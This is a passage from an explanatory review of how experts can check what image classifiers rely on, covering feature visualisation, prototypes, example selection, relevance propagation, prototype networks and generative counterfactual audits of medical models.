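- g(x) = 0 up to x = ½, and 2x − 1 from there on

Neither function falls, and they share both end points. f starts rising immediately, while g stays flat until halfway, so at x = ½, f is 1 and g is 0. If the user predicts p, the error is 1 − p for f and p for g. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, and only p = ½ keeps both down to ½. The user cannot even tell whether the score at x = ½ is closer to 0 or to 1, because either answer is wrong for one of the functions.

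For an assessor, x could be the depth of a dent in a car door, from zero to the depth in the ideal picture. A classifier that followed f would give a half-depth dent the full score, while one that followed g would give it zero and miss every shallow dent left by hail. Pictures of a smooth door and an ideal dent would be the same for both classifiers.

The problem remains even if we know that the function is a neural network, was trained on data, never falls as its inputs rise, or is made up of straight segments. For convex functions, which can only curve upwards, the guaranteed error might be slightly lower, but it still cannot go below a quarter of the range.

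The full guarantee holds for just two of the classes that Geirhos and colleagues examined:

- constant functions, which give every input the same score
- straight-line functions of a single input, because two points determine a line

Knowing a limit on how fast the function can change helps the user tell only whether a score is closer to the top or the bottom, and only if the limit is low. In the example, f and g both have a slope of 2 where they rise. If the user knew that the slope never exceeded 1, only a straight line from 0 to 1 would fit. Image classifiers are unlikely to have such a low limit, since changes too small to notice can change their scores a lot.

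Ideal examples can fail to distinguish two models even when each is a linear formula with two inputs. Geirhos and colleagues prove this with a pair of formulas, adapted here to lending. Suppose debt and income both run from 0 to 1. One credit model calculates risk as debt alone, and another as 1 minus income. Both give the highest risk to an applicant with maximum debt and no income, and the lowest to one with no debt and maximum income. The models can therefore share the same ideal bad borrower and the same ideal good one, and a credit officer who had seen only those two examples could not tell which model the bank was using. Yet for an applicant with maximum debt and maximum income, the first model gives a risk of 1 and the second a risk of 0.

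These worst-case results show that a large error is possible for some input, not that predictions usually fail. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they do not establish how often training on real data produces such functions.

People can sometimes make useful predictions from such pictures. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), which Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants saw the pictures that most and least activated a unit, then chose which of two photos activated it strongly. They did better than chance. The task was easier than predicting the score of an arbitrary photo, because one photo had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. The theorem allows for such success, but it means that users cannot know in advance which units the pictures will work for.

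The proofs also suggest that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using existing data on how well people could interpret each one. People tended to do worse with units whose gradient changed direction more during the first few optimisation steps (a correlation of −0.36). But the researchers found no relationship between interpretability and how far the whole optimisation strayed from a straight line. They call the evidence preliminary.

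### The reply from Prototype Generation

Geirhos and colleagues first released their paper in 2023, and Tagade and Rumbelow responded to it the same year in *Prototype Generation*. They answered the theorem by arguing that ordinary testing has the same weakness, since two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. They therefore present prototypes as a complement to accuracy figures.

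Neither a random test set nor a prototype can give certainty about a classifier, but a random test set can be used to estimate its accuracy. If the classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen photos, its accuracy on further photos from the same source is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. A prototype is a single extreme picture, so it can't support an estimate like this.

They responded to the sanity check with measurements on 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they made a prototype and averaged the activations of 100 photos. They then measured how closely the prototype, individual photos of the class and photos of other classes matched that average. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation across all layers.

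| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photos of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photos of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes were closer to the class average than real photos were. They also scored far higher than pictures made with the older method. For three classes shown side by side (mosquito net, Alaskan malamute and flute), the older pictures scored between 0.22 and 0.33 on ResNet-18, and the prototypes between 0.53 and 0.61. Optimising a picture for a class score therefore doesn't have to produce unnatural activations.

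The lead over same-class photos is modest, at 0.04 in one network and 0.06 in the other, while the reported standard deviations range from 0.05 to 0.07. The lead over photos of other classes is larger, at 0.13 and 0.16, and addresses the original criticism more directly.

The comparison also differs from the one in *Don't trust your eyes* because it uses an average of 100 photos rather than individual photos. Averaging smooths out unusual backgrounds and positions. These details make a real photo less similar to the average, but a prototype may not have them. A prototype can therefore be closer to the average than a typical photo is, without being a better guide to how the network handles any particular photo.

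Under Tagade and Rumbelow's definition, a prototype must match the class average at least as well as any natural image does, in every layer. Measured by rank correlation, their prototypes did so in only 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 147 of InceptionV1's 224.

The evidence is weaker still because the researchers tuned the method by choosing the random transformations that gave the highest path similarity, so a high score on that measure partly reflects their choice. In their favour, they tuned on only one class and one network, and the settings also worked for 11 other classes and a second network. But they tuned for similarity to real photos, not for success in revealing what the network relies on.

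Eleven classes are also a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000, and each had only one prototype. The original experiment used only ten classes, although it had ten pictures for each. Neither result shows how well a prototype would do for an untested class, let alone for car damage.

Geirhos and colleagues describe this check as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, every cow in the training photos stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A generated picture of a realistic cow on grass would pass because it would activate the network much as the photos do. An expert would see a good cow and have no reason to suspect that the unit was responding to the grass. Similarly, if a prototype for "break" shows a cracked headlamp with its light on, an expert would have no reason to suspect that the network might be responding to the light.

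### Later methods and the sanity check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that passes the check. It starts from a real photo instead of noise and changes the photo to raise a chosen score, but subtracts a penalty if the activations in an intermediate layer move too far from those of the original. The check here used Pearson correlation, which compares the activations themselves instead of their ranks. Conventional visualisations failed again, while the altered photos were closer to natural images of the class than those images were, on average, to each other. Without the penalty, the results moved closer to those of conventional visualisations.

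The result is weak evidence that the pictures are faithful, because the penalty acts directly on the kind of quantity the check measures. The researchers also warn that viewers might misread the pictures. When they raised the "school bus" score on a photo of an iguana, the program added bus-like features. A viewer might conclude that the network had found something like a bus in the original photo, although that photo had strongly lowered the score. The researchers suggest using an attribution map to limit which changes the viewer sees.

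Görgün and colleagues mainly used other tests for VITAL, the method that matches the activations of real photos. In one, they mapped activations in ResNet50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. Pictures made with the Fourier recipe all landed on one spot, far from any real photo, while VITAL's landed in the middle of the photos of the right breed. This is a good sign, though VITAL was designed to match real activations.

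A generated picture can match photos inside the network and still be of little use to a person. Pictures from DeepInversion, an older method that also uses activation statistics, were close to the right photos there too, and ResNet50 assigned all of them to the intended class. But Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them.

### Several runs can give different pictures

Runs that start from different noise can produce different pictures, so someone has to choose which one the expert sees. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found that the picture with the highest score, which seems the natural choice, need not be the most recognisable.

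Bladon and Bent studied a model that predicts how strongly an image or video will activate each part of the human cortex. They optimised images for seven brain regions, with five runs for each. For a region that responds to faces, all five runs produced features such as eyes, noses and jaws, but arranged them differently. The image with the clearest face did not have the highest score. The runs differed partly because they started from different noise, but small numerical variations in the graphics processor could also make two runs with the same starting noise diverge.

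The generated images also scored much higher than an ordinary photograph. The best greyscale picture produced a predicted activation of 0.339 in the face region, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face, though this comparison used only one photograph. A colour version reached 0.343 but had a pink and teal texture laid over the face. The two scores were almost identical, so comparing them would not reveal that the colour version contained much more visual noise.

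Zhou and colleagues base their objection to extreme images on a mathematical problem they call typical-set mismatch. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence contains around 60. Images have far more than 100 dimensions, so the highest-scoring image can be just as untypical.

Bladon and Bent recommend inspecting several runs and choosing a representative picture by eye. In their own published grid, they replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had ever produced. Choosing this way is risky for someone looking for faults, because the most recognisable picture is also the one that best fits what people already expect. Suppose four runs for "dent" produced reflections and the fifth produced a hollow in a door. Showing the assessor only the fifth would hide the reflections,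 which are the most useful clue. It is safer to show all the runs, with their scores, and to treat features that recur as better leads than features that appear once.

### Using a picture as a lead

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these visualisations to explore a model, not to confirm beliefs about it, and combining them with other evidence such as real examples. A lit headlamp in a prototype for "break" is therefore a reason to test the classifier on new photos, as Tagade and Rumbelow did after seeing a face in their gown prototype.

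A feature's absence from a prototype is even weaker evidence. If no lamp appears in the prototype, the classifier may still respond to lamps, because the picture shows only one way to get a high score. An assessor who finds nothing odd in a prototype should therefore test as many photos as they would have without it.

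## What can real examples from the data show an expert?

A program can search existing photos instead of generating a picture. It runs a collection of claims photos through the classifier, records the logit for "dent" for each one, sorts the photos by that score and shows the assessor the top nine. Every picture shows a real car, so the assessor doesn't have to work out which details came from an image generator.

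The same search works for a channel inside the network if the program can access the channel's activations, but it must reduce each photo's grid of activations to one number before it can sort the photos. Summing the grid favours photos in which a feature appears many times. Taking the highest value finds photos in which one small area activates the channel strongly, and Achtibat and colleagues note that these photos can be harder to interpret.

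### Looking below the top few

Nine photos from a collection of 10,000 can mislead an assessor about what a classifier counts as a dent. If all nine show crumpled bumpers in bright daylight, the assessor would probably conclude that the classifier has learned a sensible concept of a dent. But the classifier might also label shallow hollows, dirty doors and reflections of trees as dents in the next 2,000 photos.

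Sampling photos from across the range of scores shows an expert more of what a model has learned. The program can sort the photos by score, split them into ten equal groups, and show ten random photos from each group with their scores. These samples would also reveal the difference between the two classifiers in the earlier example that agreed on a smooth door and an ideal dent, because photos of half-depth dents would appear near the top of one classifier's range and near the bottom of the other's.

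Ten photos can suggest a fault but are too few to measure how common it is. If three of the ten photos in a group show reflections, the true share could be between about 7% and 65%. Extra photos are worth adding from around the score at which the classifier changes its answer, because small differences decide the outcome there. Low-scoring photos that assessors labelled "dent" are also useful, since they show what the classifier misses.

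### Typical examples and the ones they leave out

Photos with the same score can still differ in every other respect. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents a different approach, MMD-critic, which summarises a whole collection in two small sets of real examples. The first set contains prototypes, which together resemble the collection, and the second contains criticisms, which the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues added the criticisms because people tend to over-generalise from typical cases.

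MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of examples differ. It depends on a similarity function k, which is usually 1 for two identical examples and approaches 0 as they become less alike. For m prototypes z and n examples x in the full collection,

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

In words, this is the average similarity among the prototypes, minus twice the average similarity between the prototypes and the collection, plus the average similarity within the collection. The averages include each example's similarity to itself. A result of zero means the prototypes have the same make-up as the collection by this measure.

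Suppose a collection contains ten photos: four of dents, four of scratches and two of broken lamps. The similarity k is 1 for two photos of the same kind of damage and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within the collection is then (16 + 16 + 4)/100 = 0.36. The table compares three ways to choose two prototypes.

| Prototypes | Average similarity among prototypes | Average similarity to the collection | MMD² |
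|---|---|---|---|
| A dent and a scratch | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| A dent and a broken lamp | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Two dents | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

A dent and a scratch fit best as prototypes, so no broken lamp appears among them. To choose criticisms, the program subtracts each photo's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the whole collection. This gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for a dent or a scratch and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for a broken lamp. The program looks for the largest differences in either direction, so it picks a broken lamp. For real collections, MMD-critic adds one example at a time, choosing the one that helps most, and favours criticisms that differ from each other.

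When MMD-critic is run on raw photos, its calculation doesn't use the classifier, so two insurers with the same photos but completely different classifiers would get the same examples. These examples can help an expert discover that a collection has hardly any broken lamps, for instance, but they don't show what a model has learned.

To bring in the model's answers, an assessor could run the program once on the photos that the classifier labelled "break" and once on those that assessors labelled "break". If lit but undamaged lamps appear only in the classifier's set, the assessor has reason to check whether the classifier mistakes them for breaks. This method needs only the model's outputs, so a credit officer could do the same with the applicants a rented model rejects.

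Another way is to change k so that it compares the classifier's activations instead of pixels. Two photos then count as similar if the classifier represents them similarly. Kim and colleagues came close to this when they compared ImageNet photos using an image network's internal representations, but they left evaluating models with model-dependent similarity to future work. The choice matters because two photos of the same dent, taken a step apart, differ at almost every pixel, so comparing raw pixels might group photos by the brightness of the road. The Alan Turing Institute also warns, in *Prototype and Criticism Models*, that the selection depends heavily on the similarity measure, and adds that choosing the number of examples takes domain expertise.

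Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned new images to one of two groups after seeing all the images, a random few, prototypes alone, or prototypes with criticisms. They reported that the selected examples helped, but only three people took part, each answering 21 questions. The task tested how well people understood the data rather than a model.

### Choosing examples by their effect on the decision

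Like VITAL's pictures, examples chosen by activation may show features that the classifier detects but doesn't use. Achtibat and colleagues address this with Concept Relevance Propagation, which traces how much each internal channel contributed to a particular decision.

Concept Relevance Propagation builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for a class and divides it among the units in the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs added 2 and 1 to its sum, the inputs receive 4 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer back to the pixels gives an ordinary attribution map. Concept Relevance Propagation also blocks the relevance of every channel except one at a chosen layer, so its map shows only the parts of the photo that affected the decision through that channel.

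The program then searches a collection for reference images that show what the channel responds to. It ranks images by the channel's relevance to the class, rather than by how strongly the channel activates, and masks everything except the parts that mattered.

Ordinary maps for the age-estimation network marked everyone's eyes, but reference images let Achtibat and colleagues identify which features mattered. They attributed a child's estimate of 3 to 7 years to large irises and round eyes, and a young adult's estimate of 25 to 32 to more visible whites of the eyes and more noticeable eyebrows. For the person placed in the 60-plus group, the features were wrinkles on and around the eyelids and pronounced tear sacs beside a large nose. An expert on ageing can dispute the relevance of any of these features, which is hard to do with a bright patch over the eyes.

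Another of their examples shows how much activation and relevance can differ. Several channels in an ImageNet network responded to buttons of all kinds and looked redundant. But channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did roughly the opposite.

The researchers also used the method to trace a shortcut. In a photo of a safe, the attribution map highlighted a watermark. The photos that most activated the relevant channels suggested that these channels responded to white strokes, while the photos in which the channels were most relevant showed written characters. The researchers searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels and found similar watermarks on photos of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. When they switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, they found that it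 had helped the network recognise the safe but had not been decisive. Removing the channel shared by these classes could do harm, because the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and for spiders' webs.

Descriptions such as "written characters" and "large irises" come from the people looking at the images. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names they gave to channels are subjective. Someone with access to the network's weights has to prepare the images, but the assessor doesn't need to understand the calculation.

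### The horse classifier and the source tag

Attribution maps of real photos revealed the best-known shortcut of this kind. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photos that researchers had used for years as a standard test. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small visual patterns in an image. Both recognised horses very accurately.

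The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photos, the older Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner crediting the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed, since people rarely look through a whole data set. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photos, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they added a tag to a photo of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

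People had to inspect maps one at a time to find the tag this way, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis. This method makes an attribution map for every photo of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and links similar ones. It then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, and people inspect only the groups that stand out.

For horses, the program sorted the maps into four groups. In one, the classifier had relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it had relied on the source tag, with upright photos in one group and wide photos in the other. The program probably separated these two because it compares maps position by position. This is a limitation, since a feature that moves around the frame may end up scattered across groups. A car's headlamp would therefore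 be harder to find than a tag that is always in the same corner, which is easy to detect.

The grouping rediscovered the tag and also exposed a fault that the team had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of other photos. In photos of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

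### Networks that compare photos with stored examples

The methods so far select examples for a model that already exists. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) instead designed ProtoPNet, a network that compares its input with real examples as part of its calculation. They tested it mainly on identifying 200 species of bird, and also on identifying models of car.

ProtoPNet first turns a photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers. It stores ten prototypes for each class, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype, the network finds the cell at the smallest distance d and calculates

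similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is high for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A weighted sum of all the similarities gives the logit for each class. In one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the closest match to a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, while the closest match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

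During training, the program pulls each photo towards at least one prototype of its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes. It then replaces every prototype with the nearest cell from a training photo of the same class, so the numbers the network uses come from the patch that an ornithologist sees beside the new photo. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary network with the same base.

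### Parts that match for the network but not for people

The explanation "this looks like that" assumes that patches close together in the network's measure also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the network can place patches close together when they look different to people, and far apart when they look alike.

They first added noise to parts of bird photos, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. People could not see the difference. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with very high similarity.

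Few claimants would craft such noise, so their other experiment is more relevant to an insurer. They compressed the training photos of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a company collected photos from different sources. The trained networks found strong matches in compressed test photos, but similarity and accuracy both dropped sharply on the uncompressed versions, which looked almost the same. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression. An expert looking at the matched patches would have seen two birds' heads, with no hint of this. If a garage that handles badly damaged cars always sends compressed photos, a damage classifier could learn the same shortcut.

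In *HIVE* (2021), participants rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet that arranges the comparisons in a decision tree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was not statistically significant.

The stored patches may also be poor examples. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. For snowmobiles, three of the ten showed background. In their study, 15 people judged prototypes for ten everyday classes, and only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes counted as fully useful for identifying the class. Yet people who had to choose among the ten classes after seeing the prototypes were right 98% of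 the time. People can easily guess "snowmobile" if one patch shows the whole vehicle, so a correct guess is little evidence that all the patches are sensible.

In some later work, people inspect the prototypes and remove those that depend on something irrelevant. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, points out that this requires prototypes with a clear meaning. If one patch contains a dent, a badge and a reflection, an assessor can't tell whether to keep it.

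### Turning matches into rules for a class

ProtoPNet explains one photo at a time. *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations* (Parise and Mac Namee, 2025) summarises the model's behaviour over a whole class as if-then rules. A program converts each similarity score to "present" or "absent" and passes the results to a rule learner. The learner adds conditions that separate one class from the rest, then removes those that don't help on held-out photos. One rule labels a bird a black-billed cuckoo if prototypes 77 and 78 are present and prototype 22 is absent. All three prototypes show plumage patterns.

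An expert can question such a rule without looking at hundreds of photos. An ornithologist might ask why it should matter that a certain pattern is missing, or collect photos of cuckoos that break the rule.

But the rules only roughly match the network. On ten species, they gave the same answer as the network for 70.37% of test photos. They were correct for 71.60%, compared with 85.13% for the network. The test set contained only about 80 photos, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Even at 80%, the rules would misdescribe one in five of the network's decisions. There were also 71 rules, about seven per species, with an average of 2.42 conditions each, and a rule is clear only if the patches it mentions are clear. Parise and Mac Namee have not yet tested whether the rules help people.

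### Shared features and missing cases

Real examples rarely show which of their common features matters. Nine photos that score highly for "break" might all show a cracked headlamp, at close range, with the bulb lit. Any of these features could explain the scores, and more photos of the same kind would not show which one does. Showing smaller patches helps only partly. Elhadri and colleagues note that a match between two patches does not reveal whether the network compared their colour, shape or texture. They also reproduce patches from a model of neighbourhood house prices, and each patch contains several things that might have affected the estimate.

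A search also cannot find what the collection lacks. If an insurer's photos all date from summer, no ranking or grouping of them will reveal that the classifier mistakes snow on a bonnet for damage. Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the source tag because so many of the horse photos had one. To show that the tag alone could make the classifier label a car as a horse, they had to add it to a photo of a Ferrari themselves.

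## How do altered images reveal what a model relies on?

Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a photo of a Ferrari to make a counterfactual image, which is an image altered so that the model's output changes. Ideally, the altered image differs from the original in only one attribute. If the model's answer then switches from "car" to "horse", the tag must be responsible. Two unaltered photos rarely allow such a clean comparison because they usually differ in several ways.

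An assessor who already suspects that the classifier relies on lit lamps can ask someone to edit a photo by hand. A program can also look for alterations that nobody has thought of. It might start from a photo that the classifier labels "no damage" and search for a similar image that the classifier labels "break". The assessor then compares the two and judges whether the difference should affect the label.

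### Visible and invisible changes

The simplest search looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. For an original image x and a desired answer t, the program looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), t),

where f is the classifier, the loss is high while the classifier's answer differs from t, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The cheapest solution is usually an adversarial example, with the same kind of faint speckle as in unconstrained feature visualisation. It reveals that the classifier is fragile, but the two photos look identical to a person, so an assessor has nothing to agree or disagree with.

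In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with photos of the retina. They had trained a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. When they used its gradients to add signs of disease to a healthy retina, the new lesions were hardly noticeable. They got visible lesions by also using a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes. Like most recent methods, theirs also uses an image generator to make the altered image look real.

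### StylEx in four stages

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) used a generator called StylEx to find visual attributes that affect medical classifiers. Most of the team worked at Google, which funded the study.

They first trained a classifier for each task and tested it on images kept out of training. A classifier that does no better than guessing has learned nothing worth visualising, so they aimed for an AUC of about 0.8 or more. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

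They then trained StylEx's generator on the same images. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. A list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls what StyleGAN2 produces, and changing one often changes a single recognisable property of the image.

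An ordinary StyleGAN2 might leave out subtle details that only the classifier uses. To prevent this, Lang and colleagues added an encoder so that the generator could redraw real photos. Training penalised the generator if the redrawn photo looked different from the original or produced a different output or activations in the classifier. If a classifier relied on faint streaks in the lens of an eye, for example, the generator would be penalised for omitting them.

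In the third stage, a program raised and lowered each style coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, redrew the photo and recorded the classifier's new probability. It repeated this for many images and counted how often changing each coordinate shifted the probability by more than 0.15. The team kept the coordinates with the highest counts but discarded any that moved predictions in opposite directions, to avoid changes that made the images unrealistic.

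Finally, they showed a panel images in which each attribute was stronger or weaker. The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and clinical specialists, with an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a cardiothoracic radiologist for the chest X-rays. The specialist described what changed, and the full panel then discussed why the change might help the classifier, considering how clinics had taken the images and which patients were in the data.

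### From cataracts to eyeliner

Lang and colleagues applied this procedure to eight tasks. The table gives one attribute for each that raised the classifier's probability.

| Type of image | Prediction | AUC | Attribute that raised the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens |
| Outside of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker, denser eyeliner |
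| Outside of the eye | High blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.97 | Darker image |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones |

Cataracts served as a positive control, a case with a known answer, because doctors can see them in such photos. StylEx picked out two recognised signs of cataract, spokes running from the edge of the lens towards its centre and a dimmer red reflex, the glow of light returning from the back of the eye. If it had missed both, there would be little reason to trust it on tasks that doctors cannot do by eye.

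For low haemoglobin, one attribute made medical sense, since the classifier's probability rose as the blood vessels on the white of the eye became less prominent. Another attribute was eyeliner, which also tracked the classifier's own prediction of female sex. The panel noted that low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age and concluded that eyeliner was probably a confounder, meaning it occurs with the condition in the data without being a sign of it. Developers would need to address this before considering the classifier for use.

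The X-ray classifier was more likely to label darker images abnormal. (The paper's abstract calls these images underexposed, while its results call them over-exposed but specify that they were darker.) The panel attributed this to portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to leave their beds and which vary more in exposure. A classifier could therefore learn to associate poor exposure with illness. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two kinds of X-ray.

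The pale eyelid margin was a possible discovery. The panel suggested that it might reflect disease of the meibomian glands, which produce oil along the edge of the eyelid. This disease is more common in people with diabetes. The panel also listed other explanations, including irritants, hygiene and make-up. The blood-sugar classifier's AUC was 0.70, well below the team's target, so this is only a lead for medical research.

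Knowing where the data came from also helped the panel interpret a puzzling result for blood sugar. A thicker pale ring around the cornea, which is associated with age, lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photos came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were healthier than usual. Someone who knew only the anatomy of the eye could easily have missed this explanation.

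### What the panel could not settle

The altered images test how the classifier responds. If its probability of low haemoglobin rises when only the eyeliner gets thicker, then eyeliner affects that probability, at least in generated images. This does not explain why eyeliner and haemoglobin are linked in the data, and the panel could offer only hypotheses. Lang and colleagues stress that they did not design the method to assess causes. They also present it as a way to study models and data sets, not as an explanation for doctors to rely on for an individual patient.

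For some attributes, the experts could see a change in the animation but could not describe it clearly or explain it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but it limits the method as a check, because an expert cannot say whether a classifier should use a property that nobody can name. Large changes to a coordinate could also produce unrealistic images.

StyleGAN works best on images with a similar layout, such as X-rays or retinal photos. Lang and colleagues warn that it can work less well on images with varied backgrounds, poses and distances, such as clinical photos of skin. Photos of cars in insurance claims vary in the same ways. Training the generator also takes a lot of images and computing power.

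### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied a different generator to skin images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The classifiers were meant to distinguish harmless from malignant skin lesions, and the audit focused on how they told melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from conditions that resemble it.

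The team audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model that its developers had described as performing at the level of dermatologists
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the model that won a melanoma competition in 2020

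Each of the five classifiers was run on dermoscopic images, which come from a device that magnifies the skin and reveals its deeper layers, and on clinical images, which are ordinary photos. All five performed unsatisfactorily on a third collection, which could not have been in their training data.

DeGrave and colleagues adapted Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which also uses a GAN. The generator G receives a photo x and a target c from 0 to 9, and draws a new version G(x, c). Training has three goals. The new image should look real to a discriminator. The classifier's probability of malignancy for it should be close to c/10 + 0.05, which ranges from 0.05 for a target of 0 to 0.95 for a target of 9. And if the generator receives its own altered image with the original photo's target, it should approximately restore the original, which discourages it from discarding details.

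The team changed which real images the discriminator compares with the generated ones, which matters for interpreting the results. In the original method, the discriminator compared images generated for a given target with real images that the classifier had scored in the same range. If malignant-looking lesions often appeared beside a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers to its "malignant" images even if the classifier did not use them. In the new version, the discriminator compares generated images with all real images, so the generator is less likely to add such features.

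DeGrave and colleagues made the alterations larger than the minimum so that people could see them. To do this, they reduced the weight on restoring the original image from 100 to 3, a value they chose by eye. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

### How dermatologists turned pictures into attributes

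For every photo, the generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version, and the dermatologists compared these with each other instead of with the original. If the generator slightly blurred every image, the blur would appear in both versions, so nobody would mistake it for something the classifier used.

The team kept a pair only if the classifier put its two images on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Two dermatologists then rejected images with visible faults. To make the classifiers comparable, the team used only photos that had passed these tests for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, which gave 960 pairs across the classifiers.

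The same two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was supposed to look malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then noted every feature they saw differ between the two and which image had more of it.

For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The team grouped similar descriptions, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became a single attribute, and gave them the resulting list for the remaining pairs. The dermatologists could still add entries for things the researchers had not anticipated. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, which is a lot of specialist time but far less than the computing time.

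For each classifier, the team counted how often the dermatologists had noted an attribute, and assigned the attribute a direction only if it was stronger in one version at least twice as often as in the other. The count measures an attribute's influence only indirectly, because it also depends on how common the attribute is, how readily the generator changes it and how easily people notice it.

### What matched clinical practice and what did not

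Darker lesion pigmentation was the most frequently noted difference for every classifier and both types of image. It appeared in most pairs and usually indicated malignancy, as it does for dermatologists. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or to the number of colours in a lesion. SIIM-ISIC in particular responded to a blue-white veil, a recognised sign of melanoma.

ModelDerm was an exception. On dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on, it treated darker pigmentation as a sign of a harmless lesion. Its judgements about which image in a pair looked malignant agreed with the dermatologists' less often than chance would predict.

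Attributes outside the lesion also affected some classifiers, including hair, brown spots, a pink tint and the texture of the surrounding skin. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use these features of the surrounding skin. A few might still carry medical information. For instance, brown spots can reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. The pink tint was harder to justify because it often covered the whole image, as a change in lighting or camera settings would, and it shifted some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant".

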